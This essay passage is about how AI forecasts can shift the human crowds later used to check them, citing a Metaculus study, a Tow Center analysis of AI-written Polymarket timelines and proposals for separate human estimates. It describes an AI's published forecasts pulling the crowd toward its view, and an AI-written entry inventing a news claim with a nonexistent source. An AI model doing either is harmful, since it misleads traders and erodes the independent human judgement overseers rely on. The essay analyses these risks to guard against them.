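An AI's forecasts can influence the crowd that later checks it. Suppose the AI estimates 80% and the crowd estimates 60%. The AI publishes the average of its own estimate and the crowd's current forecast, and a fifth of the crowd copies the published figure. After a few rounds, the AI publishes 71% and the crowd's forecast is 62%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 9, although neither has any new evidence. An overseer with the original forecasts would still see the 20-point disagreement.

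If developers then train another model on the crowd's 62%, some of the first AI's opinion will be in the new model's "human" prior.

Spiro looked for this kind of influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', with a correlation of 0.20. But both were moving towards the truth, and after Spiro allowed for that, the remaining influence was small and not statistically significant. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also measured the crowd in early 2023, before the three models existed, so it is weak evidence about today's crowds.

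AI output can also reach traders on the market's own pages. Columbia University's Tow Center analyzed AI-written news timelines on 152 Polymarket markets, with over 65,000 entries, according to CJR. One entry falsely reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a run for president and linked to an Associated Press article that didn't exist. The analysis didn't measure whether the false entries affected prices. But an AI that used that timeline to explain the market's price would be relying on a claim another AI had made up.

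Forecasting platforms could ask people to submit an estimate before consulting an AI, and publish those estimates separately. That would preserve a human forecast for later comparison, as long as people kept taking part. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives another reason to keep them involved, which is that working through a forecast has value beyond the final number. For example, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.
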